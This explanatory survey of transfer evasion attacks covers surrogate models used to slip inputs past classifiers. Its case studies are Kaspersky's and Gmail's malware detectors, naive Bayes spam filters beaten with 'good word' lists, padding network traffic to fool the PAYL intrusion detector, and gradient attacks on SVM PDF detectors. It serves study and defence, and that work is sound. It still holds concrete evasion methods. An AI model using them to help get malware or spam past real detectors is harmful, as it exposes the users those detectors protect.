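# Surrogate Models and the Transfer of Evasion Attacks Between Classifiers

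## What is a transfer attack, and what does the attacker know?

A transfer attack is a way of fooling a machine-learning classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker trains their own classifier for the same task, alters an input until that classifier gets it wrong, and submits the altered input to the real one. Researchers call the real classifier the target model and the attacker's classifier the surrogate model, or sometimes the substitute, proxy or shadow model. A transfer attack is a form of evasion attack because the attacker changes only the input, not the target. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the target's training data.

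Suppose an attacker wants to get a malicious program past an antivirus product whose detector runs on the vendor's servers, where the attacker cannot inspect it. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, simulated this situation in an exercise that PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates to June 2021. Kaspersky's researchers trained a neural network similar to their product's detector on about 300 million files, half of them malware. They then acted as an outsider who could work out from the client software which properties of a file the detector uses, and who could learn the verdict on any file by scanning it. They collected and labelled new files, trained several networks with different numbers and sizes of layers, and altered malware until these networks classified it as harmless. They only added new sections and text strings, which in most cases leaves a program working.

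The researchers had helped about 89% of the malicious files evade detection when they had full access to the original network. Attacks developed on the copies had similar and sometimes better results, but took more steps.

Attacks built on a copy do not always work this well. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the model that Gmail used to recognise file types and route attachments to the right malware scanner. When they changed ten bytes per file, their attacks succeeded 90% of the time with full access to the model and 35% of the time with a single copy that had the same architecture. Much of the research on transfer tries to explain such gaps.

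Both exercises came from researchers working with the defender. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, mentions another demonstration, in which researchers trained a shadow model to get past the security firm ProofPoint's email filter. NIST adds that the demonstration led to no attacks in the wild. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists training proxy models as one way adversaries prepare to attack an AI system. An attacker can do some of this work offline, where the defender can't detect it.

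### Scores, boundaries and losses

A classifier takes an input, described as a list of numbers called features, and returns a label. For a malware detector, the features might be counts of keywords in a file, and the labels −1 for legitimate and +1 for malicious. Most classifiers first compute a real-valued score, the discriminant function g(x), and then compare it to a threshold. Here the threshold is zero, so a file with a negative score is labeled legitimate and any other file is labeled malicious. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. To evade the detector, an attacker changes a malicious file so that it crosses this boundary but still works as intended.

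The loss is a number that grows as the score disagrees more with the true label. Training chooses parameters that keep the average loss on the training data low, and it usually adds a penalty, called regularization, that limits how closely the model fits quirks in the data. Stronger regularization gives a less complex model.

Four kinds of classifier recur in the experiments:

- A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes g(x) = w·x + b, with one weight in w for each feature and a constant b. Training seeks a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and the constant C sets the price of training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. A large C therefore means weak regularization and high complexity.
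- A kernel SVM scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples: g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, αᵢ its learned weight and k the similarity function. With the common RBF kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), similarity fades with distance and the boundary can curve.
- Logistic regression uses the same linear score as the linear SVM but converts it into a probability, and it trains on a different loss. C works in the same direction.
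- A decision tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a fixed value, until it reaches a label. Its output jumps at those values and is flat between them, so it has no useful slope to follow; its complexity depends on its depth. A random forest combines many such trees.

Small neural networks also appear throughout. They pass the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and their usual regularizer is weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

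### How far the attacker may change an input

The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input feature while the model stays fixed. An attacker uses it to choose which features to alter and in which direction, and the standard attack takes repeated small steps along it. For a linear model, the gradient of the score is the weight vector w, which is the same at every input. An attacker without access to the target uses the surrogate's gradient, which helps to the extent that it points in the same direction as the target's.

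An attacker who could change a malicious file without limit could replace it with a blank page, so the perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change. What a given ε allows depends on the norm used to measure size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature.

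Suppose a linear detector has two features with weights 3 and −4, and an attacker wants to lower its score with ε = 1. Under ℓ1, the best attack spends the whole budget on the second feature, raising it by 1, which lowers the score by 4. Under ℓ2, the attacker changes the features in proportion to their weights, lowering the first by 0.6 and raising the second by 0.8, which lowers the score by 5. Under ℓ∞, each feature can move by a full unit, which lowers the score by 7. A budget therefore means very little without its norm, and the differences between norms are much larger with hundreds of features.

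The choice of norm usually depends on the application. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files using ℓ1, so the budget was the number of keywords an attacker could add. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, also used ℓ1 for Android malware, where each feature records whether something such as a permission is present. They used ℓ2 for images of handwritten digits, where many faint changes matter more than a few strong ones.

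For images, the norm is an imperfect substitute for checking that the picture still shows the same thing, which is hard to do automatically. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in ℓ2. Demontis and colleagues attacked MNIST's 8s and 9s at budgets up to 5. At the top of that range, a perturbed digit's original label may no longer be correct, so their results at ε = 1 are better evidence of a real weakness. For malware, as Nasr and colleagues argue, a file that still does its damage is still malware however many bytes have changed, and the budget measures the attacker's effort.

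### What the attacker knows

Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge by four items: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimises) and the trained parameters. Perfect knowledge means having the trained classifier. An attacker who has the parameters has little further use for the training data, and Biggio and colleagues leave it out of their definition of perfect knowledge. Limited knowledge is anything less, though studies define the boundary differently. The ability to query the target, by submitting inputs and observing the outputs, is separate from these four items.

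| Setting | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | known or not needed | known | known | known | not needed |
| Limited, Biggio and colleagues | similar sample | known | known | unknown | optional, for labels |
| Limited, Demontis and colleagues | similar sample | known | unknown | unknown | none |
| Kaspersky | fresh files | known | copies were also neural networks | unknown | for labels |
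| Nasr and colleagues | similar sample | known | known | unknown | none before the final attempt |

In every row the attacker knows the features. This assumption matters little for images, because the features are the pixels, but it is substantial for malware detectors, which might rely on properties of a file that an outsider would struggle to guess. Kaspersky's researchers did not study the case in which the company extracts the features on its own servers, which they judged the most difficult for an attacker.

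The common labels "white-box" and "black-box" hide these distinctions. White-box corresponds to perfect knowledge. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently and asks them to state exactly what access they allow. For example, Demontis and colleagues call their setting black-box, yet their attacker knows the features and can draw data from the same distribution as the target's training set. NIST gives those two assumptions as typical of a "gray-box" attack. Results from papers that use the labels differently can look contradictory when the attackers started with different information.

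An attacker can use queries in two ways. In a query attack, they use no surrogate and adjust an input according to the target's answers until it evades the target. Alternatively, they can have the target label the surrogate's training data, so that the surrogate learns the target's mistakes as well as the task. Biggio and colleagues did this in their PDF experiment, and Kaspersky's researchers used both the network's own verdicts and those of the full antivirus product. Goodfellow observes that an attacker who trains only on their own data relies partly on luck, whereas one who can query the target can get a better surrogate with more effort.

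### Why overshooting helps

An attacker can pose the problem in two natural ways. In a minimum-distance attack, they look for the smallest change to the input that flips the model's label. In a maximum-confidence attack, they limit the size of the change and, within that limit, try to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong class.

When the attacker knows the model's parameters, a minimum-distance attack is enough in principle, and it makes the least conspicuous change. Biggio and colleagues still advise against it because it only just crosses the boundary, so a defender can undo it with a small change to the threshold. The weakness is worse with a surrogate, because the surrogate's boundary and the target's lie in slightly different places, and a point just past one may not be past the other. Suppose that, in the direction of attack, the surrogate's boundary is 2.0 units from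 a malicious file and the target's is 2.3 units away. The minimum-distance attack stops just after 2.0 and fails on the target, while an attack that uses a full budget of 3 crosses both boundaries.

How far an attacker must push an input past the surrogate's boundary depends on the gap between that boundary and the target's. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports measurements of this gap for pairs of models trained on MNIST. For one pair of neural networks, the first model's boundary was an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64 from the input along the attack direction, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart on average. Going by those averages, a change about a fifth larger than the minimum needed to cross the first boundary would cross both. This supports preferring maximum-confidence attacks, as Demontis and colleagues do for the same reason.

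The further an attack overshoots, the larger the change it makes and the more likely it is to enter a region with no training data. The surrogate's score there is close to arbitrary, so its confidence is a poor guide to how the target will respond. To address this problem, Biggio and colleagues added a term to their attack that moves it towards known legitimate files.

### Counting a transfer

The transfer rate is the share of evasion points made on the surrogate that also fool the target. Studies differ on which points to include in the denominator and what counts as fooling the target.

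Some measures of transfer include all perturbed points. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared transfer between models trained with the same technique and between models trained with different ones, which they call cross-technique transfer. Their formula counts the inputs whose label from the target changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. A stricter measure includes only points that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate after it, and gives the share of those that also fool the target. Demontis and colleagues instead report the target's test error under attack, which is the share of attacked test inputs that the target gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway.

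In a hypothetical experiment with two classes, an attacker alters 1,000 test inputs to fool a surrogate. The target misclassified 50 of them before the attack and still does, and it now misclassifies another 430. For 700 of the inputs, both models were right before the attack and the surrogate was wrong after it. The target is also wrong on 420 of those 700 after the attack.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
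|---|---|---|
| Changed labels among all perturbed points | 430 / 1,000 | 43% |
| Only points that fooled the surrogate and were right before | 420 / 700 | 60% |
| Target's test error under attack | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |

A single paper can use more than one of these definitions. Papernot and colleagues describe the rate in prose as the proportion of adversarial samples that the target misclassifies, which would be 48% on the invented counts, but their formula gives 43%. The discrepancy disappears as the target's ordinary error approaches zero, so it matters little for an accurate digit classifier.

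The choice of which files to count matters a great deal for a malware detector. Kaspersky's researchers set their threshold so that the network would wrongly flag only one legitimate file in 100,000, and at that setting it caught about 60% of malware. They counted only files that the network had detected before the attack. If they had counted all the malware, the error would have been about 40% before the attack and, if the 89% removal rate held for the same collection, near 93% after it.

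The stricter count can make a weak attack look strong. If an attack fools the surrogate on only 10 of 1,000 inputs and 9 of those transfer, its transfer rate is 90%, even though only 9 of the 1,000 inputs fool both models. This rate is useful to an attacker who has one file that has evaded the surrogate and wants to know its chances against the target. The test error under attack, compared with the error without any attack, is more useful to a defender who wants to know how often the detector will fail on attacked files.

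## What did early attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors show?

Researchers were attacking spam filters with stand-in models by 2004, although they did not yet describe the results in terms of transfer. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes his earlier attempt to beat POPFile, a spam filter he had written. He sent one user the same short spam message 10,000 times, adding random words to each copy. Each copy contained a web bug, a remote image that a mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message, so he could see which copies had got through. He trained a second filter on the words in those copies and found a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

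The second filter was effectively a surrogate model, trained on the target's decisions. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and a mail program that blocks remote images defeats it. He did much worse without feedback. When he just added random words, 0.04% of his messages got through.

Many spam filters of the time, including POPFile, used naive Bayes. A naive Bayes filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight of log[P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]. A message's score is the sum of its words' weights, plus a constant that reflects how common spam is, so the filter is a linear classifier. A spammer who needs to keep the incriminating words can outweigh them by adding words with negative weights.

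### Common words against two filters

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested whether a spammer could do without feedback by choosing better words. They added between 10 and 400 words to a spam message a few lines long, making 1,000 versions at each length. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with some spammy-looking ones removed. They tested the versions on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections.

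CRM114 caught every version. With 50 common words added, SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions unsure and none legitimate. With 100 words it labelled 943 legitimate, and with 200 it labelled all of them legitimate. Dictionary words were less effective, and adding 400 of them got only 858 versions through.

Wittel and Wu suggest that CRM114 counted some sequences of common words as evidence of spam. Their experiment cannot confirm this because they trained the two filters differently, SpamBayes on every training message and CRM114 only on those it got wrong. They also started from a single spam message.

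### Good words, with and without feedback

Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which is another name for logistic regression. Both are linear, but naive Bayes sets each weight separately, while logistic regression fits all its weights together to separate the classes. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam when both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

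Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through, and a word with a weight of −0.01 provides 1% of that reduction. This let them use the average weight of an attack's chosen words to calculate how many words it would need.

They tried three passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback from the filter:

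- In a dictionary attack, the spammer adds random dictionary words.
- In a frequent word attack, the spammer adds the words that are most common in ordinary English. Lowd and Meek took these from 1987 Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, and 1992 posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.
- In a frequency ratio attack, the spammer ranks words by how often they occur in one of those English collections relative to a public archive of spam, and adds the words at the top.

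In the active attacks, the spammer can send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them. They start with a legitimate message and change it towards a spam message one word at a time, until they have a message that the filter only just blocks. They then add each dictionary word to that message separately, and any word that gets it through must be a good one. The version that needs fewer test messages stops when it has found enough good words. The other version also compares good words against spammy ones to find the good words with the largest weights.

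| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | makes spam look worse | makes spam look worse | none |
| Frequent words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | none |
| Frequency ratio | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 | none |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

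The ranges for the passive attacks cover the four English collections. Some of the larger figures are extrapolated beyond the length of the word list, so a spammer could not have carried out those attacks as described.

Lowd and Meek's figure for passive attacks, 150 words or fewer against either filter, uses the best word list for each filter. The Reuters list needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy, while the Usenet list needed 257 and 149. A spammer without feedback would not know which list to pick, and every list needed at least 256 words against one of the two filters.

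The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat with feedback. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a spammer who could find its best words needed very few of them. When Lowd and Meek regularized the maximum entropy filter more strongly, which shrinks the weights, attacks with feedback needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

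### Is a word list a surrogate model?

Choosing words by frequency ratio amounts to training a naive Bayes surrogate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "meeting" occurs 40 times per 100,000 words in the spammer's sample of ordinary English and twice per 100,000 in their sample of spam. Its frequency ratio is 20, and a naive Bayes filter trained on those samples would give it a weight of log(2/40), or about −3.0. The weight is the negative logarithm of the ratio, so ranking words from the highest ratio down gives the same order as ranking them from the most negative weight up. Lowd and Meek make this connection, noting that a spammer with the filter's exact training data and settings could recover its exact weights.

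A spammer only needs to know which words lower the filter's score fastest. They don't set a threshold, because they aren't trying to predict whether a given message will get through, and they can add more of these words than necessary.

The surrogate's training data was very different from the target's. Lowd and Meek assumed that a spammer would have trouble collecting legitimate email, so they used public text instead. A word list built from 1987 news articles still beat a 2004 Hotmail filter with 112 words.

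Personal filters should be harder to copy. Paul Graham, whose essays popularised Bayesian spam filtering, argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are ones like the names of a recipient's friends, which spammers cannot know. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, tested a way round this by collecting uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the public web. His filter classed around 40% of them as "pure ham" (ham is slang for legitimate mail). He found this less effective than getting feedback, but it needs no test messages.

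*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) tested one frequency-ratio list against three kinds of spam filter. The experiment added 500 words from the list to half of the spam in each test set, then measured the share of all spam each filter caught when 90% of the messages it flagged were spam. That share fell from 98.6% to 56.7% for logistic regression, from 98.4% to 53.1% for an SVM and from 98.4% to 50.0% for naive Bayes. Since half of the spam had no added words, results near 50% suggest that most of the altered messages got through.

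These results look like cross-technique transfer from an implicit naive Bayes surrogate. They also show that the attacker needs to know little about the target's features, since only about 10% of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used. However, Jorgensen and colleagues had better data than a real spammer would have, because they built the list from their whole collection of email, including the messages they used to train the filters.

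### Why common words fail in some tests and work in others

According to Graham-Cumming's review, Lowd and Meek showed that random and common words are ineffective against naive Bayes. But Wittel and Wu got a spam message past SpamBayes by adding 100 common words. These findings are compatible because the tests measured different things.

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired for Lowd and Meek because the average dictionary word had a positive weight in their filters, which counts towards spam. Most email was spam by then, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so a random word was more likely to be a sign of spam. Adding common words did lower the score, but very slowly, because words that are common everywhere are also common in spam and so have weights close to zero. A spammer would have to add about 900 or more of them to a typical message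 for the attack to work.

Wittel and Wu gave their attack several advantages. They removed spammy words from the list, a crude version of the frequency ratio method. Their message was also only a few lines long and had almost no header information, so the added words had little evidence of spam to outweigh.

The filter's training data mattered even more. After the paper came out, contributors to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list discussed why their filter had done so badly. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, suspected that legitimate messages from a public collection contain many more common words than one person's mail does. In the same thread, Meyer (2004) reran the experiment. When he trained SpamBayes on public collections, it labelled 781 of 1,000 messages with 100 added words as legitimate. When he trained it on his own mail, it labelled none as legitimate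 with up to 400 added words, under any of three training methods.

The attack still had some effect on Meyer's personal filter, where many of the messages became "unsure". The unaltered spam message had scored 0.998 out of 1 on that filter, compared with 0.928 on the one he trained on public mail. It therefore started further from the boundary, and the added words were less effective at lowering its score.

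### Reverse engineering a linear filter

An attacker who can send enough test messages doesn't need to guess at the training data. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many queries an attacker needs to find a nearly optimal evasion of a linear classifier. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other input to see its label. Each change to the ideal malicious input makes it less useful to the attacker, who therefore looks for an accepted input that loses little of that usefulness. This doesn't require learning the whole classifier.

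With numerical features, however, the attacker more or less learns the classifier. They change the features of a blocked input one at a time to match an accepted one, until the label flips. The last feature they changed must have a non-zero weight. They use it to place an input at a known distance from the boundary, then measure how far they must move each other feature before the label flips. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the move, so these distances reveal the relative weights to any precision the attacker wants. The attacker then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, like the ℓ1 attacker in the earlier two-feature example. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

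Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so the attacker can't make gradual changes. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method always works. They gave an approximate method for an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible. The attacker starts with an accepted message and undoes every change from the ideal spam that isn't needed to get past the filter. They then look for pairs of changes that they can replace with a single one. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

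In experiments on the Hotmail filters, the median result was within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst was 50% above it. The median message needed 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a useful starting pair, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy.

The median run against naive Bayes took 261,000 queries when the attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, and 25,000 when they could use only the 1,000 most frequent. That is a lot of email for one evading message, whereas a list of good words works for many. In their good word paper, Lowd and Meek estimate that 100,000 test emails would be reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.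 They also suggest testing only the words with the best and worst frequency ratios, which in effect uses a surrogate to narrow the search and queries to the target to finish it.

### Blending into normal network traffic

PAYL, an intrusion detector from the mid-2000s, works without examples of attacks. It records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length, and raises an alarm when a packet's byte frequencies differ too much from that profile. A variant uses pairs of consecutive bytes. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) showed how an attacker could evade both versions by estimating the profile.

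Fogla and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls a computer that exchanges traffic with the victim and knows which detector protects the victim's network. The attacker records some of the normal traffic and runs the detector's own learning algorithm on it to build an "artificial profile". The attacker then encodes and pads the malicious data until its byte frequencies match this profile. The profile is a surrogate that uses the same algorithm and features as the target and differs only in its training data.

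Fogla and colleagues trained the detector PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, over 4 million packets, and let the attacker learn from the next day's traffic. The attacker stopped recording once its profile of the traffic had almost stopped changing, which took 8 to 14 packets for single bytes and 18 to 40 for byte pairs. An attack that used these profiles evaded both versions of PAYL at thresholds where PAYL caught every attack from an older evasion tool.

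More recorded packets brought the artificial profile closer to the real one, with diminishing returns over the 50 packets that Fogla and colleagues plotted. They did not report how the evasion rate changed with the number of packets, so their results don't show how few an attacker would need. In theory one could be enough, since an attack that perfectly imitated a normal packet would look just as normal.

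Splitting the attack across more packets left more room for padding in each, so the packets matched normal traffic more closely. With 1,460-byte packets and single-byte profiles, one attack packet was enough to evade a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate on normal traffic, but the attacker needed three when the rate was 10%. The real detector scored the altered packets as less normal than the attacker's copy did, but the difference was too small to trigger an alarm.

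Fogla and colleagues propose having the detector count pairs of bytes a secret distance apart, which would make the attacker's copy of it less accurate. The attacker would then have to guess the distance as well as estimate the detector's profile. Fogla and colleagues had only preliminary results on how well such a detector would work.

### One surrogate at a time

None of these studies compared many pairs of surrogate and target. Fogla and colleagues always used the target's own algorithm as the surrogate. Lowd and Meek varied the text used to build their word lists but always ranked the words in the same way, and Jorgensen and colleagues tried three main types of target with effectively one type of surrogate. These results therefore can't show whether an attacker does better with a surrogate of the same type as the target, or whether some types make better surrogates in general. Answering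 those questions would take an experiment that used each of several learning techniques as both surrogate and target.

The studies also do not show whether the approach works beyond classifiers that add up evidence. In a linear spam filter, a good word lowers the score by the same amount in every message. In a decision tree or a neural network, the same word could lower the score of one message and raise the score of another, so a fixed list of good words might transfer much less well.

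## How is a support vector machine evaded through a surrogate?

When a classifier's boundary is curved, the most useful change depends on the input, so the attacker has to work it out again after every change. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues published a general method for doing this with a surrogate, which they tested on SVMs and small neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the SVM version in more detail.

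### From collected files to an evading one

An attacker who knows the target's features and type of classifier, but not its parameters or training data, proceeds as follows:

1. Collect malicious and legitimate files from a source similar to the one that supplied the target's training data.
2. Label them. An attacker who can query the target uses its verdicts, and one who can't uses the files' true classes.
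3. Train a classifier of the target's type on these files. This is the surrogate, and its discriminant function is ĝ(x).
4. Starting from the malicious file x⁰, change the features little by little to lower ĝ as far as the budget allows.
5. Submit the result to the target.

The fourth step is a constrained minimisation:

x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between the altered file and the original. To solve it, the attacker computes the gradient of ĝ at the current point, scales it to length 1 and moves a fixed distance t in the opposite direction:

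x ← x − t · ∇ĝ(x) / ‖∇ĝ(x)‖

If a step takes the file outside the budget, or breaks a rule about which changes are possible, the attacker moves the file back to the edge of the permitted region. They continue after the surrogate's label flips, since the target's boundary may be farther away, and stop when another step barely lowers the score.

This procedure finds the lowest score the budget allows if the surrogate is linear. With a nonlinear surrogate, the descent can instead stop at a local minimum where the surrogate still classifies the file as malicious.

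### The gradient of an SVM

In the SVM's score, g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, only the similarity function k depends on the input, so the gradient is

∇g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ)

Most training examples have αᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum. The rest are the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

For a linear SVM, k(x, xᵢ) is the dot product x·xᵢ, whose gradient is xᵢ. The sum is then Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, which equals the weight vector w.

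For an SVM with the RBF kernel, the gradient of each similarity is

∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

When the attacker steps against the gradient of the whole score, each malicious support vector pushes the file away and each legitimate one pulls it closer. The strength of the push or pull depends on the support vector's weight αᵢ and fades quickly with distance, so nearby support vectors have the most influence and the direction changes as the file moves. The direction also depends on which examples the attacker collected, so a surrogate could match the target well in one part of the feature space and badly in another.

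### One step on two features

Suppose a target PDF detector counts only scripts and comments, and scores each file as 0.9 × scripts − 0.5 × comments − 0.6. The attacker's surrogate has learned to score files as 0.8 × scripts − 0.6 × comments − 0.5. A malicious file with 3 scripts and 1 comment scores 1.6 on the target and 1.3 on the surrogate, so both classify it as malicious.

The surrogate's gradient is (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. With a step size of 1, the attacker subtracts it from (3, 1) and gets (2.2, 1.6). The surrogate's score falls by 1, to 0.3, and the target's falls to 0.58. A second step leads to (1.4, 2.2), where the scores are −0.7 and −0.44. Both models now classify the file as legitimate.

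No real file has 1.4 scripts, however, and removing scripts could disable the malware. When features are counts, Biggio and colleagues have the attacker change one feature at a time by a whole unit. The attacker picks the feature with the largest gradient entry among the changes that are possible and that lower the score. If counts can only go up, the only useful move in the example is to add comments:

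| Comments added | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −0.4 |

After three comments the file evades the surrogate but not the target. An attacker who uses a budget of four or more evades both.

### Attacking a PDF malware detector

A PDF file is a set of linked objects, such as pages, images and scripts, and keywords in the file give each object's type. The detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked used the count of each keyword as a feature, for about 100 features in total. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the format allows a user to append a new version to an existing document. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the attacker only increase the counts, by adding at most 50 keywords in total.

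The experiment used 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 legitimate files from the web. These were split at random into a training half and a test half, and the split was repeated five times. For each target, five surrogates were trained on 100 files apiece, drawn from the test half and labelled by the target. The surrogates used C = 100, which penalises training errors heavily, so that they would reproduce the target's labels as closely as possible. The targets mostly used weaker penalties, so the surrogates matched their type of classifier but not their exact configuration.

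For each target, they set the threshold to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured the share of malicious files the target missed as the budget grew. This share includes malware that the target would have missed without an attack, but such malware was rare because the targets classified almost every test file correctly.

An attacker with perfect knowledge got almost every malicious file past the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. Since a linear SVM has the same gradient everywhere, the attack added the same keyword repeatedly, usually /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files. The RBF SVM was harder to evade.

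An attacker with limited knowledge evaded the target only slightly less often than one with perfect knowledge, using surrogates trained on a fifth as many files as the target. Surrogates trained on true labels worked about as well as those trained on labels assigned by the target.

### Scores with nothing to descend

The neural networks seemed much more robust than the SVMs, even when the attacker knew everything about them. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the attack's use of gradient descent. Far from the decision boundary, a network's score can be almost constant, so the gradient is close to zero and the descent stops after a few steps or never starts.

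A network that outputs a probability can easily behave like this. Suppose it converts a raw score z to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is about 0.1 at z = 2 but only 0.000045 at z = 10. If the network gives a file a very high probability of being malicious, a change that lowers z substantially hardly moves that probability. The attacker rescales the gradient to keep the step from shrinking, but the probability falls by so little that the stopping rule ends the attack.

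The attack's optional density term, which pulls the file towards known legitimate files, gives the attack a direction to follow even where the classifier's score is flat. It made the networks much easier to evade, and it helped against an RBF SVM when the attacker had perfect knowledge. It didn't help against linear SVMs, where it only led the attack away from the shortest path to evasion. In the 2014 follow-up, Biggio and colleagues report that it brought no significant improvement against the RBF SVM under limited knowledge.

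RBF SVMs can have the same problem. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, varied γ, which controls how fast the kernel's similarity fades with distance. For a file 2 units from the nearest support vector, the similarity is exp(−0.4), or 0.67, when γ = 0.1, and exp(−40), effectively zero, when γ = 10. A large γ can leave wide gaps between the two classes where the support vectors have effectively no influence, and a descent that enters one gets stuck.

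In a test on MNIST, Han and Rubinstein tried to turn 3s into 4s within 30 steps. Plain descent succeeded on every image with γ = 0.01 and on 14.8% with γ = 0.125. Both SVMs were 99.5% accurate on unaltered digits. These figures alone don't show that a larger γ makes an SVM secure.

They then attacked SVMs that distinguish all ten digits. Such a model computes one score for each digit and chooses the highest. Plain descent lowers the score of the current digit, but it can lower its closest rival's as well, so that the ranking never changes. Han and Rubinstein instead descended the ratio of the highest score to the second highest:

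x ← x − t · ∇(f₁(x) / f₂(x))

This favours changes that lower f₁ relative to f₂. Against SVMs with γ = 0.5, it raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, so those models were no harder to fool than the others once the attacker had a better objective. The method works less well when the second score is negative. It can't work with only two classes, because one score is then the negative of the other and their ratio is always −1, so it would not work against the PDF detector.

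An attacker can also choose a surrogate whose score is easier to descend than the target's. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish attackers who lack only the target's data from those who also use a different learning algorithm. The second group includes attackers who know the target's algorithm but find it too hard to optimise against. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, similarly recommends optimising against a surrogate with a smoother objective and then testing the result on the target. If attacks on the smoother model transfer to the target, a flat score protects it less than a direct attack would suggest.

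### Surrogate SVMs on handwritten digits

Han and Rubinstein also tested their ratio attack through surrogates in a larger experiment than the PDF one. They divided 50,000 MNIST training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained an RBF SVM on each, with γ = 0.5 and C = 10. Each model was about 95% accurate and served as the surrogate for attacks on the other four, so surrogate and target differed only in their training images.

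The surrogate and the target rarely start misclassifying an image at exactly the same point, so Han and Rubinstein altered every image 15 times and counted a success if the target misclassified it within those 15 steps, whether the surrogate did so earlier or later. Once the surrogate's label flips, the two leading digits swap places in the ratio, and continuing to decrease the ratio would move the image back to where it came from. The attacker therefore increases the ratio from then on, which moves the image further past the surrogate's boundary.

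| Surrogate | Target | Success within 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM | RBF SVM, different images | 65.0% to 72.4% |
| Linear SVM | Linear SVM, different images | 54% to 71% |
| RBF SVM | RBF network | 61.3% to 69.1% |

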